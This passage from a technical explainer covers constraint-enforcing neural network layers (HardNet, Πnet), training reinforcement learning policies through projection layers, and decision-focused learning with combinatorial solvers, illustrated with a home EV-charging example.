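A layer that restricts a network's output might also restrict what the network can learn. Min and Azizan prove that theirs does not, in the following sense. Neural networks are universal approximators: a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. If $G$ varies continuously with the observation, a network with the HardNet layer can come as close as desired to any continuous function that always satisfies the constraints. The key step is a bound on how much the layer can magnify an error. For any feasible target $f$,

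$$\|f-u\|\le\big(1+2\,\|G^{+}\|\,\|G\|\big)\,\|f-\hat u\|,$$

so making the proposal accurate enough makes the corrected decision accurate too. For the two rows in the house, the factor in brackets is about 6.2. It grows without limit as two rows become nearly parallel. For a true projection the factor is 1, which means that the correction never moves a decision further from any feasible target, including the best one. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

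In one test, a network learned to solve problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, the most constraints the rank condition allows. With the HardNet layer, it met every constraint and reached an average objective of −14.10, where lower is better. IPOPT, a conventional solver, reached −14.28 but took 1,182 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 for HardNet. A plain network violated all 50 equations, so its lower objective of −27.43 does not represent a better solution.

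A second test suggests that the quality of the proposals can matter more than the size of the correction. A simulated wheeled robot had to drive around two obstacles. A standard controller with a solver that returned the nearest safe command had an objective value of 948 (lower is better), while a network trained with the HardNet layer had 519, and neither violated a constraint.

*Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) uses the same layer for flow-conservation and capacity constraints, and *HardNet++* (2026) extends it to nonlinear constraints by repeatedly linearising them.

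### More limits than outputs

Even the simple house breaks the rank condition, because it has two outputs but three ranges, one each for the grid connection, the charger and the battery. The battery row, $(0,1)$, is the grid row $(1,1)$ minus the charger row $(1,0)$, so $GG^\top$ has no inverse. Numerical software usually offers a more general pseudoinverse that still returns an answer. If the battery can charge or discharge at up to 4 kW, the usual proposal becomes 6.0 kW for the charger and 2.6 kW for the battery. With the household's 2 kW, the connection then carries 10.6 kW, an overload of 1.4 kW.

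*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested HardNet on problems that don't meet its conditions. With five outputs, three equations and five inequalities, HardNet violated nearly all of the equations, although by no more than about 0.014 on average in the worst case. In a driving test with three obstacles, the simulated robot hit two.

The paper's own layer works for any number of linear limits. When the proposal is infeasible, the layer goes through every combination of limits that has no more limits than there are outputs. For each combination, it computes a point where those limits hold with equality. It then discards the infeasible points and returns the remaining point closest to the proposal. A trainable term can move each point along its limits. If that term is zero, the result is the nearest feasible point, which for the house is again 5.3 and 1.9 kW.

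The house has six one-sided limits if the limit on exports to the grid counts as one, so there are only 21 combinations of one or two limits. Forty limits on 40 outputs would give about $10^{12}$ combinations. On the five-output problems, the layer met every constraint and took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, compared with 0.002 seconds for HardNet and 26 seconds for IPOPT. A reduced version that checks fewer combinations took 0.7 seconds.

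### Πnet: two easy projections in turn

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the true projection and computes it faster. It uses operator splitting, which describes the feasible set as the overlap of two simpler sets that are each easy to project onto, and alternates between the two projections.

For the house, a third variable $q$ represents the combined power of the car and the battery. The set $\mathcal A$ contains every triple in which $q$ equals the sum of the other two. The set $\mathcal K$ contains every triple in which each number is within its range: 0 to 7.4 kW for the car, −4 to 4 kW for the battery and at most 7.2 kW for $q$. Projecting onto $\mathcal K$ means clipping each number separately. To project onto $\mathcal A$, the layer subtracts $q$ from the sum of the other two, then subtracts a third of this difference from the car and from the battery, and adds a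 third to $q$. In larger problems, every inequality gets its own extra variable, and all equations go into $\mathcal A$.

The layer keeps a running list of numbers, $s$, and repeats three steps of the Douglas–Rachford algorithm. The subscript 1 marks the original variables and 2 the added ones, and $\Pi$ stands for projection onto a set:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z&=\Pi_{\mathcal A}(s)\\
t_1&=\Pi_{\mathcal K_1}\!\left(\frac{2z_1-s_1+2\sigma\hat u}{1+2\sigma}\right),\qquad t_2=\Pi_{\mathcal K_2}(2z_2-s_2)\\
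s&\leftarrow s+\omega\,(t-z)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first step makes the equations hold. The second clips every number to its range and mixes in the proposal $\hat u$, so that the process moves towards the feasible point nearest to $\hat u$. The third adds the difference between $t$ and $z$ to the running list. When $t$ and $z$ are equal, the point lies in both sets and the process has converged. The settings $\sigma$ and $\omega$ affect how fast the process converges but not which point it reaches.

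With $\sigma=0.5$, $\omega=1$ and a start at $(7.4,\;4.0,\;11.4)$, the first pass leaves the car and battery where they were, but clipping lowers the third entry of $s$ to 7.2. In the second pass, the mismatch is $11.4-7.2=4.2$ kW, so the car and the battery each lose 1.4 kW. The values of $z$ then approach the answer quickly:

| Pass | Car (kW) | Battery (kW) | Total (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.40 | 4.00 | 11.40 |
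| 2 | 6.00 | 2.60 | 8.60 |
| 3 | 5.53 | 2.13 | 7.67 |
| 4 | 5.38 | 1.98 | 7.36 |
| 5 | 5.33 | 1.93 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 5.31 | 1.91 | 7.22 |
| Limit | 5.30 | 1.90 | 7.20 |

Each pass cuts the excess over 7.2 kW to a third of its previous value, leaving about 0.2 watts by the tenth pass. For linear constraints, the process always converges if the feasible set is not empty, and the error falls exponentially with the number of passes. Πnet stops after a fixed number of passes, so its output satisfies the equations but can violate the inequalities slightly.

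The same scheme also works for some curved convex sets, though it can converge more slowly. *LMI-Net* (2026) applies it to inequalities between matrices, which control engineers use, for instance, to prove that a system is stable.

### Speed and accuracy of Πnet

Grontas and colleagues tested the layer on problems with a non-convex objective and linear constraints. The small version had 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, and the large version had ten times as many of each. They compared four methods. One used IPOPT to search for the best decision directly. The other three trained a network to propose decisions, then corrected them with Πnet, a general solver from the JAXopt library, or DC3, an earlier method that satisfies the equations and then takes a few gradient steps to reduce inequality violations. The table gives median times for solving the 1,024 test problems one at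 a time and as a batch.

| Method | Small, one | Small, 1,024 | Large, one | Large, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 33 ms | 42 s | 10 s | 3 hours |
| Network with JAXopt | 13 ms | 0.14 s | 58 ms | 19 s |
| Network with Πnet | 5.6 ms | 0.013 s | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |
| Network with DC3 | 1.9 ms | 0.002 s | 1.6 ms | 0.025 s |

A decision counted as solved if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective was within 5% of IPOPT's. Πnet solved the vast majority of the problems. DC3 was faster, but on the large problems its violations and optimality gaps were too big for practical use. JAXopt gave worse decisions than Πnet, though part of that may come from shorter training. The JAXopt network went through the training data 12 times, compared with 50 for Πnet, because even 12 passes took about 14 hours on the large problems.

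The comparison with the 2019 software of Agrawal and colleagues is cleaner because both layers got the same number of training rounds on the small problems. Their decisions were almost equally good, with average optimality gaps of 0.35% for Πnet and 0.36% for the older layer, as one would expect from two ways of computing the same projection. Training with Πnet took 4 seconds on a graphics processor and 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Training with the older layer, which runs only on an ordinary processor, took about 10 minutes.

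Πnet was slower than the conventional solver OSQP on single small problems with a convex objective, taking 5.5 milliseconds per problem compared with OSQP's 0.6 to 1.9. A controller for one house, which corrects two numbers every few seconds, would therefore benefit from Πnet only during training, when a program can project thousands of proposals together.

The timings also depend on whether the constraints are rescaled beforehand. With rescaling, the layer converged in 50 passes on the large problems, whereas a tuned version without it used 350. In all these tests, only the right-hand sides of the equations changed from one problem to the next. If the coefficients change too, the layer must recompute a pseudoinverse each time, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of variables instead of the square.

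Grontas and colleagues also planned paths for up to 15 vehicles. The network produced the paths jointly, and the layer made each one satisfy the vehicle's equations of motion and its limits on position, speed and acceleration. They left out the constraint that vehicles must not collide, because the set of collision-free paths is not convex.

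## How does a network learn when its outputs are corrected by projection?

The environment reacts to the corrected decision, but training adjusts the weights that produced the network's original proposal. To account for the correction, a training method can treat the projection layer as part of the environment or as the last step of the policy.

### Two ways to train

In the dark-evening example, the network proposes 7.4 kW for the car and 4.0 kW for the battery, and the layer corrects these to 5.3 and 1.9 kW. If the layer is treated as part of the environment, the learning algorithm needs no changes. The training program stores the proposal, (7.4, 4.0), with the reward that followed. The critic then learns to predict the return that follows a proposal, and must learn the effect of the projection from the data, like any other property of the house.

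If the layer is part of the policy, the program stores the executed decision, (5.3, 1.9), and the critic learns only about feasible decisions. The program must then calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed decision, by passing gradients back through the projection.

Markgraf and colleagues call these approaches safe environment and safe policy reinforcement learning. They prove that both have the same optimal value function, which is the best expected return from each state. Projecting the outputs of any proposal policy gives a feasible policy, and every feasible policy can be obtained this way because the projection leaves feasible decisions unchanged. Any difference in results must therefore come from how well training finds good weights. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, in the environment approach, enforcing safety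 throughout training need not lower the performance a policy eventually reaches.

### Gradients through the projection

Suppose that the policy is deterministic, so it always makes the same proposal in the same state. The policy approach then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_w J=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} P^{\top}\,\nabla_u\, q(x,u)\right],\qquad P=\frac{\partial u}{\partial \hat u},$$

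where $J$ is the expected return, $x$ the state and $q$ the critic's estimate. Reading from the right, the critic gives the direction in which the executed decision should move, $P^\top$ converts it into a direction for the proposal, and backpropagation converts that into changes in the weights. The matrix $P$ is the Jacobian of the projection. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the executed decision changes with one number in the proposal.

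A solver may need dozens of iterations to find the decision, and differentiating every one of them would be slow. The implicit function theorem makes this unnecessary. If a set of equations ties the output to the input, the theorem gives the derivative from those equations alone, regardless of how the solver found the solution. For a projection, the equations are the KKT conditions. When the decision touches only the grid limit, they are

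$$u-\hat u+\lambda g=0,\qquad g^\top u=h.$$

Both equations must still hold after a small change $d\hat u$ in the proposal, so the changes in $u$ and $\lambda$ satisfy

$$du+g\,d\lambda=d\hat u,\qquad g^\top du=0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $g^\top$ gives $d\lambda=g^\top d\hat u/\|g\|^2$. Substituting this back, with $g=(1,1)$ for the house, gives

$$du=\left(I-\frac{gg^\top}{\|g\|^2}\right)d\hat u,\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

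Raising the car's proposed power by 0.1 kW raises its executed power by only 0.05 kW and lowers the battery's by 0.05 kW, because the total is already at the limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) derives the general form of $P$. For linear constraints, $P=NN^\top$, where the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors along which the decision can move while staying on the limits it touches. The other limits have no effect on $P$. The derivation requires that none of the touched limits is redundant. It also fails when the proposal lies exactly on the edge of the feasible set, where $P$ jumps from the identity matrix to $NN^\top$, but such proposals are rare enough to ignore in training.

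Gros and colleagues also show that leaving $P$ out generally biases the gradient. Two baselines tested in *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) made this mistake. The critic learned from executed decisions, but training used its gradient at the raw proposals, where it had no data.

### Action aliasing

A proposal of (6.4, 3.0) exceeds the grid limit by 2.2 kW, so the layer takes 1.1 kW from each device and again returns (5.3, 1.9). The same holds for every proposal of the form $(5.3+t,\;1.9+t)$ with $t\ge 0$. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing: many infeasible proposals lead to the same executed decision and therefore to the same reward. The matrix $P$ has rank one, and

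$$P\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose electricity is about to get cheaper, so both devices should charge more slowly for now. The critic's gradient at (5.3, 1.9) might then be (−1, −1). Multiplying it by $P^\top$ gives (0, 0), so this example doesn't change the weights. If the gradient were (1, −2), the result would be (1.5, −1.5). The network can learn from evenings like this one to shift power between the car and the battery, but not to use less in total.

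The problem is worse at corners. When the battery is full, the layer turns the same proposal into (7.2, 0), the corner where the grid limit and the battery limit meet. The decision cannot move in any direction and stay on both limits, so $P$ is zero and the gradient vanishes regardless of the critic's estimate.

Aliasing is harmless if the proposal already projects onto the best decision. It is a problem when the best decision lies inside the feasible set, or when the projected decision is stuck at the wrong corner of that set.

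In the environment approach, the problem appears in the critic. The proposals (7.4, 4.0) and (6.4, 3.0) lead to the same return, so a perfectly accurate critic would be flat between them. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. A real critic is an approximation, so its estimate may rise towards the feasible set where the true value is flat. The policy approach can't benefit from such errors, because $P$ removes the gradient along that direction exactly.

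Lin and colleagues had already identified the policy approach's version of the problem in 2021 and named it the zero-gradient issue. In one of their tests, a policy distributed 150 bikes among five stations with room for 35 each. The policy hardly learned when gradients were passed through a projection layer. The gradient with respect to the executed decision was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the proposal was close to zero at most training steps, so the layer was the cause.

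Their remedy avoids differentiating the projection. It uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which looks for the feasible decision $c$ that is best according to the critic's gradient, and trains the network to propose a point slightly closer to it:

$$\text{target}=u+\alpha\,(c-u),\qquad c=\arg\max_{v\ \text{feasible}}\ \nabla_u q(x,u)^\top v.$$

In the house example, if the critic's gradient is (−1, −1) and the battery can discharge at up to 4 kW, then $c=(0,-4)$, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the target is (4.77, 1.31). Moving the proposal from (7.4, 4.0) towards that target also moves it back towards the feasible set, in the direction that $P$ would have removed.

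This method had the highest final return on every task that Lin and colleagues tried. On a simulated running robot with a limit on its total power, the method's return was 6,513, compared with 1,399 for the differentiated layer and 3,065 for a reward penalty on the size of the correction.

### Policies that choose at random

Many algorithms use a stochastic policy, which draws each proposal from a probability distribution, typically a bell curve around the network's output. Training then makes draws that turned out well more likely:

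$$\nabla_w J=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\;\nabla_w\log\pi(\hat u\,|\,x)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the proposal's probability density and $\hat A$ is its estimated advantage, which measures how much better the return was than the policy's average in that state.

The projection maps whole lines of proposals to single points on the edge of the feasible set, which complicates the density of the executed decision. Gros and colleagues prove that the policy gradient is still correct if the program evaluates the log-density at the proposal sampled before projection and the advantage at the executed decision. The matrix $P$ does not appear in this formula.

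The two approaches are equivalent if the algorithm estimates the advantage with a state-value critic, which predicts the return from the state alone. The estimate then depends only on the states visited and the rewards received, which are the same whether the projection is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that in this case, from the same initial weights, both approaches make identical updates throughout training.

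In an experiment by Pham and colleagues, a robot arm never learned to reach its target when training used only the corrected actions in place of those the network originally sampled. They think the corrected actions were at first too far from the network's proposals to represent the policy being trained.

### Penalising the correction

A common remedy for aliasing is a penalty on the distance between the proposal and the executed decision:

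$$p=\beta\,\|\hat u-u\|^2.$$

The penalty is $8.82\beta$ for the proposal (7.4, 4.0) and $2.42\beta$ for (6.4, 3.0), so the two now affect training differently. A fixed deduction for every correction, like the one Ruddick and colleagues used in the house, would be the same for both. Markgraf and colleagues report that proportional penalties often worked better than fixed ones in earlier experiments.

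In the environment approach, the program subtracts the penalty from the reward. The critic then includes future corrections in its estimate, but the policy no longer maximises the original return.

In the policy approach, a reward penalty can't restore the direction that $P$ removes, so training must apply the penalty another way. The simplest is a per-sample loss, which adds the penalty for the current proposal directly to the actor's loss, as Chen and colleagues did for energy systems. Its gradient at (7.4, 4.0) is $\beta\,(4.2,\;4.2)$, which points along the removed direction. The per-sample loss is zero once the proposal is feasible, so it can bring proposals to the edge of the feasible set but no further.

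As an alternative, Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second critic that predicts the discounted sum of current and future penalties. Its estimate can have a nonzero gradient even where the current proposal is feasible. For instance, draining the battery at noon may satisfy every constraint but make a correction more likely in the evening. Training with this critic can therefore move proposals into the interior of the feasible set.

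### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared these methods on four simulated tasks. The first two were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. In the third, a robot called the seeker had to reach a goal with at least one obstacle in the way. In the fourth, the policy controlled a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature comfortable and the electricity bill low.

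They used two learning algorithms: TD3, which has a deterministic policy, and A2C, which has a stochastic policy and a state-value critic. For each method they trained seven policies and evaluated each on ten random seeds. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives mean returns for TD3, with each remedy at its best weight. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
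|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the environment approach performed clearly better than the policy approach on three tasks and about the same on the pendulum. Several of the policy approach's training runs failed to converge, which fits the theory that aliasing harms that approach more.

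Both remedies improved the policy approach on all four tasks. The penalty critic worked better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and energy management, where the safest actions also tend to perform well. The per-sample loss worked better on the seeker. When an obstacle is in the way, the seeker's best action usually lies on the edge of the feasible set, so moving proposals further inside does not help.

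In statistical tests, at least one of the two remedies for the policy approach matched or beat the reward penalty on every task. But the results vary widely between runs. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty and the penalty critic differ by 1.5 points, with standard deviations of 10 to 12. Choosing the best of four weights after the fact also makes the remedies look better, since the versions without a remedy had no weight to choose.

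For A2C, the two approaches without remedies gave identical returns, as the theory predicts. Despite its stochastic policy, A2C performed poorly on the pendulum without remedies. The layer corrected about 170 actions per run and the mean return was −177, which the per-sample loss raised to about −7. On the seeker, every remedy made A2C worse. With a reward penalty of weight 1, its return fell from −19 to −50 and corrections per run rose from 57 to 100.

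A policy that needs fewer corrections does not necessarily make better decisions. On the energy management task, TD3 without a reward penalty needed 17 corrections and had a return of −16.1. Adding a penalty of weight 1 eliminated the corrections but lowered the return to −23.1. The best policy on that task, trained with the penalty critic, still needed about 12 corrections per run.

Training took 3 to 12 times as long with the policy approach, and the remedies made little difference. The extra time was spent computing the Jacobian with the 2019 software of Agrawal and colleagues. Newer layers such as Πnet should narrow the gap. Markgraf and colleagues consider the environment approach without a remedy a strong baseline, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find. They recommend the improved policy approach when the gain justifies the computing time. They did not test Frank–Wolfe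 updates, so it is unclear how those compare with the penalty critic.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Policy Transport over Multi-Layer Network Feasibility Geometry*, measured how much the gradient through the layer improves a policy that allocates radio capacity and computing power in a simulated wireless network. When they kept the layer but blocked its gradient, the policy's utility fell from 12.83 to 12.17, or about 5%. This may overstate the effect, because their main experiments trained for 1,000 steps and their ablations for only 600.

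Shifting each proposal in the direction the critic favours before projecting it mattered far more. Without this shift, average utility dropped to −10.30, with a standard deviation of almost 10 over 11 training runs.

### Adding the layer only after training

A designer can avoid all of these complications by applying the layer only after training, but the decisions may be worse. Suppose the car must be full by morning and the battery hardly matters. A network trained without the grid limit does not learn to prioritise the car over the battery, and it proposes (7.4, 4.0). The layer reduces this to (5.3, 1.9), although (7.2, 0) was feasible and would have charged the car faster. A network trained with the layer could learn to propose (7.2, 0).

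Gros and colleagues make the same argument for Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and then picks the best one. If that action is infeasible, projecting it does not generally give the best feasible action, so they recommend searching only the feasible set for the action with the highest value.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often the layer intervenes. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) added a filter to a trained steering policy for electric vehicles. In ordinary tests, the typical distance from the path was 0.386 m with the filter and 0.387 m without it. From extreme starting positions, the filter intervened often but did not always keep the vehicle inside its corridor. The filter offers no formal guarantee because it only compares candidate steering commands in a short simulation.

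*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that frequent corrections can also make a system behave very differently from how it was intended to, because a filter prioritises the constraints over the task. A policy trained without the filter may keep outputting the same unsafe action.

In an early ablation, Pham and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with and without the layer. Without it, the arm took 5,350 episodes to reach a set average reward. With the layer as part of the environment, it took 4,950, but each episode lasted longer, so training time rose from 7 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 49 minutes. The large gain came from penalising violations in the network's proposed actions and then also learning from the corrected actions, which cut training to 3,250 episodes and 5 hours 48 minutes. These figures measure learning speed. Pham and colleagues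 did not test adding the layer to the network trained without it, which would have shown directly how much decision quality is lost by adding the layer late.

Recent papers mostly favour training with the filter in place but differ on whether to add penalties to the reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in use, because the policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also trains its policy through a filter but leaves safety out of the reward, so that it does not compete with the task. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines a filter with a safety term in the reward, then removes the filter after training. Its robot could still climb stairs and steer around obstacles, which suggests that the policy had learned to act safely. But the guarantee covers only filtered actions, so a designer who needs hard constraints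 has to keep the projection layer in use after training.

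## How can a network guide a solver that makes discrete choices?

The network gives a combinatorial layer a score for each option, such as sending vehicle 1 to customer A, rather than a proposed decision. This suits discrete choices, but small changes in the scores usually leave the solver's decision unchanged, which makes the network hard to train.

### From scores to an assignment

Write $\theta$ for the list of scores and $y$ for a decision, with a 1 for every option it includes and a 0 for every other option. The layer returns

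$$\hat y(\theta)=\arg\max_{y\in\mathcal Y}\ \theta^\top y,$$

where $\mathcal Y$ is the feasible set and $\theta^\top y$ is the sum of the scores of the included options. The symbol "arg max" means the decision that reaches the maximum, whereas "max" means the maximum value.

Suppose that two vehicles must each take exactly one of three requests, and no request can go to both. The network outputs these scores:

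| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Vehicle 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

If each vehicle simply took its highest score, both would drive to A. The solver considers only the six feasible assignments:

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 12 |
| A | C | 11 |
| **B** | **A** | **15** |
| B | C | 9 |
| C | A | 9 |
| C | B | 4 |

The solver sends vehicle 1 to B and vehicle 2 to A, because vehicle 1 loses only two points by going to B instead of A, while vehicle 2 would lose five. For a large fleet, a matching algorithm finds the assignment with the best total score without listing every possibility.

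The layer produces a feasible assignment from any scores, even those of an untrained network, so training affects only the quality of the decisions. The network can also select any feasible decision by scoring that decision's options at 1 and all others at −1.

Like the prizes in the vehicle-routing competition, the scores don't have to measure anything real. Multiplying all six by ten leaves the assignment unchanged. So does adding 100 to all of vehicle 1's scores, because vehicle 1 always takes exactly one request. Schiffer and colleagues describe the scores as "knobs" that the network adjusts to steer the solver towards a low-cost solution.

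### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

In predict-then-optimise, by contrast, the network learns only to forecast real quantities accurately. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed judging a forecast by the decision it leads to. Their solver minimises a cost, so let $y^*(c)$ be the cheapest feasible decision when the costs are $c$. If the forecast is $\hat c$ and the true costs turn out to be $c$, the regret is

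$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c,c)=c^\top y^*(\hat c)-c^\top y^*(c),$$

the true cost of the chosen decision minus the lowest possible cost. The name SPO comes from the paper's title.

Suppose a driver must choose between two roads that will take 10 and 12 minutes. The table compares two forecasts.

| Forecast (minutes) | Squared error | Road chosen | Regret (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10.9 | 2.21 | Second | 2 |
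| 2 and 30 | 388 | First | 0 |

The forecast that looks absurd leads to the better decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas found the same effect with 20 data points and a model that could only fit a straight line to each road's data. Lines fitted by least squares followed the data closely but crossed in the wrong place, so the model chose the wrong road over a range of conditions. Lines fitted to minimise regret looked nothing like the data but led to the right choice at all 20 points.

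Training on the quality of the resulting decision, known as decision-focused learning, helps less when the forecasting model is good. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, least squares recovers the expected costs, which are all a solver needs if the objective is linear. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path tests, the advantage of decision-focused training generally grew as the model became less able to fit the true relationship. When that relationship was strongly nonlinear, a linear model trained this way even outperformed a random forest, a much more flexible method.

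A combinatorial layer can depart further from forecasting, because the solver's problem can be simpler than the real one. Schiffer and colleagues use the example of assigning aircraft to flights. Airlines would like to minimise expected delays, which spread from each flight to the next, but generally no algorithm can do this at industrial scale. Solvers can handle a simpler problem in which each connection between two flights has a fixed cost. A network can set those costs so that the solver's plans also keep delays low. The airline keeps its existing solver, with all the constraints its engineers have built in.

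### Why the gradient vanishes

Suppose that vehicle 1 should go to A, so training should raise its score of 9 for that request. If the score rises to 10, the assignment A–B (vehicle 1 to A, vehicle 2 to B) has a total of 13, which is still below the total of 15 for B–A. The solver keeps choosing B–A until the score passes 12, then switches to A–B, and both vehicles change customers.

The derivative of the assignment with respect to the score is therefore zero everywhere except at 12, where it does not exist. Backpropagation multiplies by this derivative, so the gradient of any loss computed from the assignment is zero and the weights do not change.

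Combinatorial layers normally have zero derivatives, as projection layers do at the corners of the feasible set, where the matrix $P$ is zero. A linear function over a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner remains the best choice for a range of scores. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) points out that the exact derivatives from Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 software are therefore zero almost everywhere on such problems.

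The methods below replace the steps with a slope during training. When the policy is in use, the solver runs unchanged and returns a whole, feasible decision.

### SPO+: a slope above the steps

Regret jumps in the same way as the decision does. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother upper bound, the SPO+ loss. Write $z^*(c)$ for the lowest possible cost under $c$. The derivation has three steps:

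1. The cost of $y^*(\hat c)$ under the forecast is $z^*(\hat c)$ by definition, so for any number $\alpha$, the regret equals $(c-\alpha\hat c)^\top y^*(\hat c)+\alpha z^*(\hat c)-z^*(c)$. Replacing $y^*(\hat c)$ in the first term by whichever feasible decision makes that term largest can only increase the result.
2. Setting $\alpha=2$ fixes the scale of the forecasts.
3. The decision $y^*(c)$ is feasible but not necessarily the cheapest under the forecast, so $z^*(\hat c)\le \hat c^\top y^*(c)$. Substituting the larger quantity increases the bound again.

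The result is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_{y\in\mathcal Y}\,(c-2\hat c)^\top y+2\hat c^\top y^*(c)-z^*(c).$$

It is convex in $\hat c$, because a maximum of linear functions is convex and the other terms are linear or constant.

For the two roads, the formula depends only on $d$, the forecast for the second road minus the forecast for the first. It simplifies to

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}=\max(0,\;2-2d).$$

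The regret is 2 when $d$ is negative and 0 when $d$ is positive, so it is a step function of $d$. The SPO+ loss is a ramp that lies on or above this step. For the forecast of 11 and 10.9 minutes, $d=-0.1$ and the SPO+ loss is 2.2.

To find a direction for training, the program calls the solver with the modified costs $2\hat c-c$ and computes

$$2\big(y^*(c)-y^*(2\hat c-c)\big).$$

Here the modified costs are 12 and 9.8, so the solver picks the second road and the direction is $(2,-2)$. A step in the opposite direction lowers the forecast for the first road and raises the forecast for the second. The loss reaches zero at $d=1$, where the forecast for the correct road is lower than the other by half the true difference. This margin is useful because a forecast that only just ranks the roads correctly could easily rank them wrongly in a similar situation.

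A bound that is easy to minimise can still lead to the wrong answer. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimising SPO+ also minimises expected regret if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean and the mean costs have a single best decision. The proof assumes an unrestricted model and full knowledge of how the costs vary. They also gave an example with lopsided costs in which a forecast that minimises SPO+ loss does not minimise regret. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, derived bounds on how far regret can be from its minimum, given how far SPO+ loss is from its own.

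*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still uses the loss because regret is hard to minimise directly. The loss requires training data that include the true costs, and those costs must enter the objective linearly. A taxi operator who wants to score customers by their effect on the next hour cannot use it, because there are no true scores to compare the predictions with.

### Adding noise to the scores

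Berthet and colleagues proposed a more general remedy. During training, the program adds random noise to the scores, calls the solver, and averages the decisions over many draws:

$$y_\varepsilon(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\hat y(\theta+\varepsilon Z)\big],$$

where $Z$ is a list of random numbers, typically from a bell curve, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise.

If we add noise only to vehicle 1's score for A and leave the other five scores fixed, the solver switches to A–B whenever the noisy score exceeds 12. The table gives the share of draws in which this happens.

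| Score for A before noise | No noise | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 11 | 0% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 13 | 100% | 84.1% | 69.1% |

Raising the score from 9 to 10 has no effect without noise, but with $\varepsilon=2$ it more than doubles the share of A–B. In practice, each score gets its own noise, so training gets information about all of them.

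For noise from a bell curve, the derivative of the averaged decision is also an average over solver calls:

$$\frac{\partial y_\varepsilon}{\partial\theta}=\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\big[\hat y(\theta+\varepsilon Z)\,Z^\top\big].$$

If an option tends to appear in the solution when its noise is positive, raising its score makes the solver more likely to choose it. The method only has to run the solver and needs no access to its internal workings, so *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) classes it as a black-box approach. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) states that, for combinatorial problems with a linear objective, adding noise is equivalent to adding a smooth term to the solver's objective, which is a form of regularisation.

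The amount of noise needs some tuning. With very little, the solver's average choice again changes in steps as the scores change, and with a great deal, the noise drowns out the scores. Berthet and colleagues saw both effects in an image-classification test, although a wide range of settings worked. Adding noise also makes the scale of the scores matter. Without noise, multiplying all scores by ten doesn't change the solver's choice, but with noise, it has the same effect on the average as cutting the noise to a tenth.

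The average is not a feasible decision, but it doesn't need to be, because it is used only to train the network. With a score of 9 and $\varepsilon=2$, it is 6.7% of one assignment and 93.3% of another.

### The Fenchel–Young loss

If each training example comes with a target decision $\bar y$, the program can do without the derivative above. Berthet and colleagues combine the noise with a Fenchel–Young loss, a type of loss that measures how far the target is from being the best decision under the current scores:

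$$L(\theta;\bar y)=F_\varepsilon(\theta)-\theta^\top\bar y+\text{constant},\qquad F_\varepsilon(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{y\in\mathcal Y}\,(\theta+\varepsilon Z)^\top y\Big].$$

$F_\varepsilon$ is the highest total, averaged over the noise, $\theta^\top\bar y$ is the target's total, and the constant depends only on the target. In the survey by Schiffer and colleagues, the equation defining this function has "arg max" where it should have "max". The arg max is a decision, which is a list of zeros and ones, but a loss has to be a single number.

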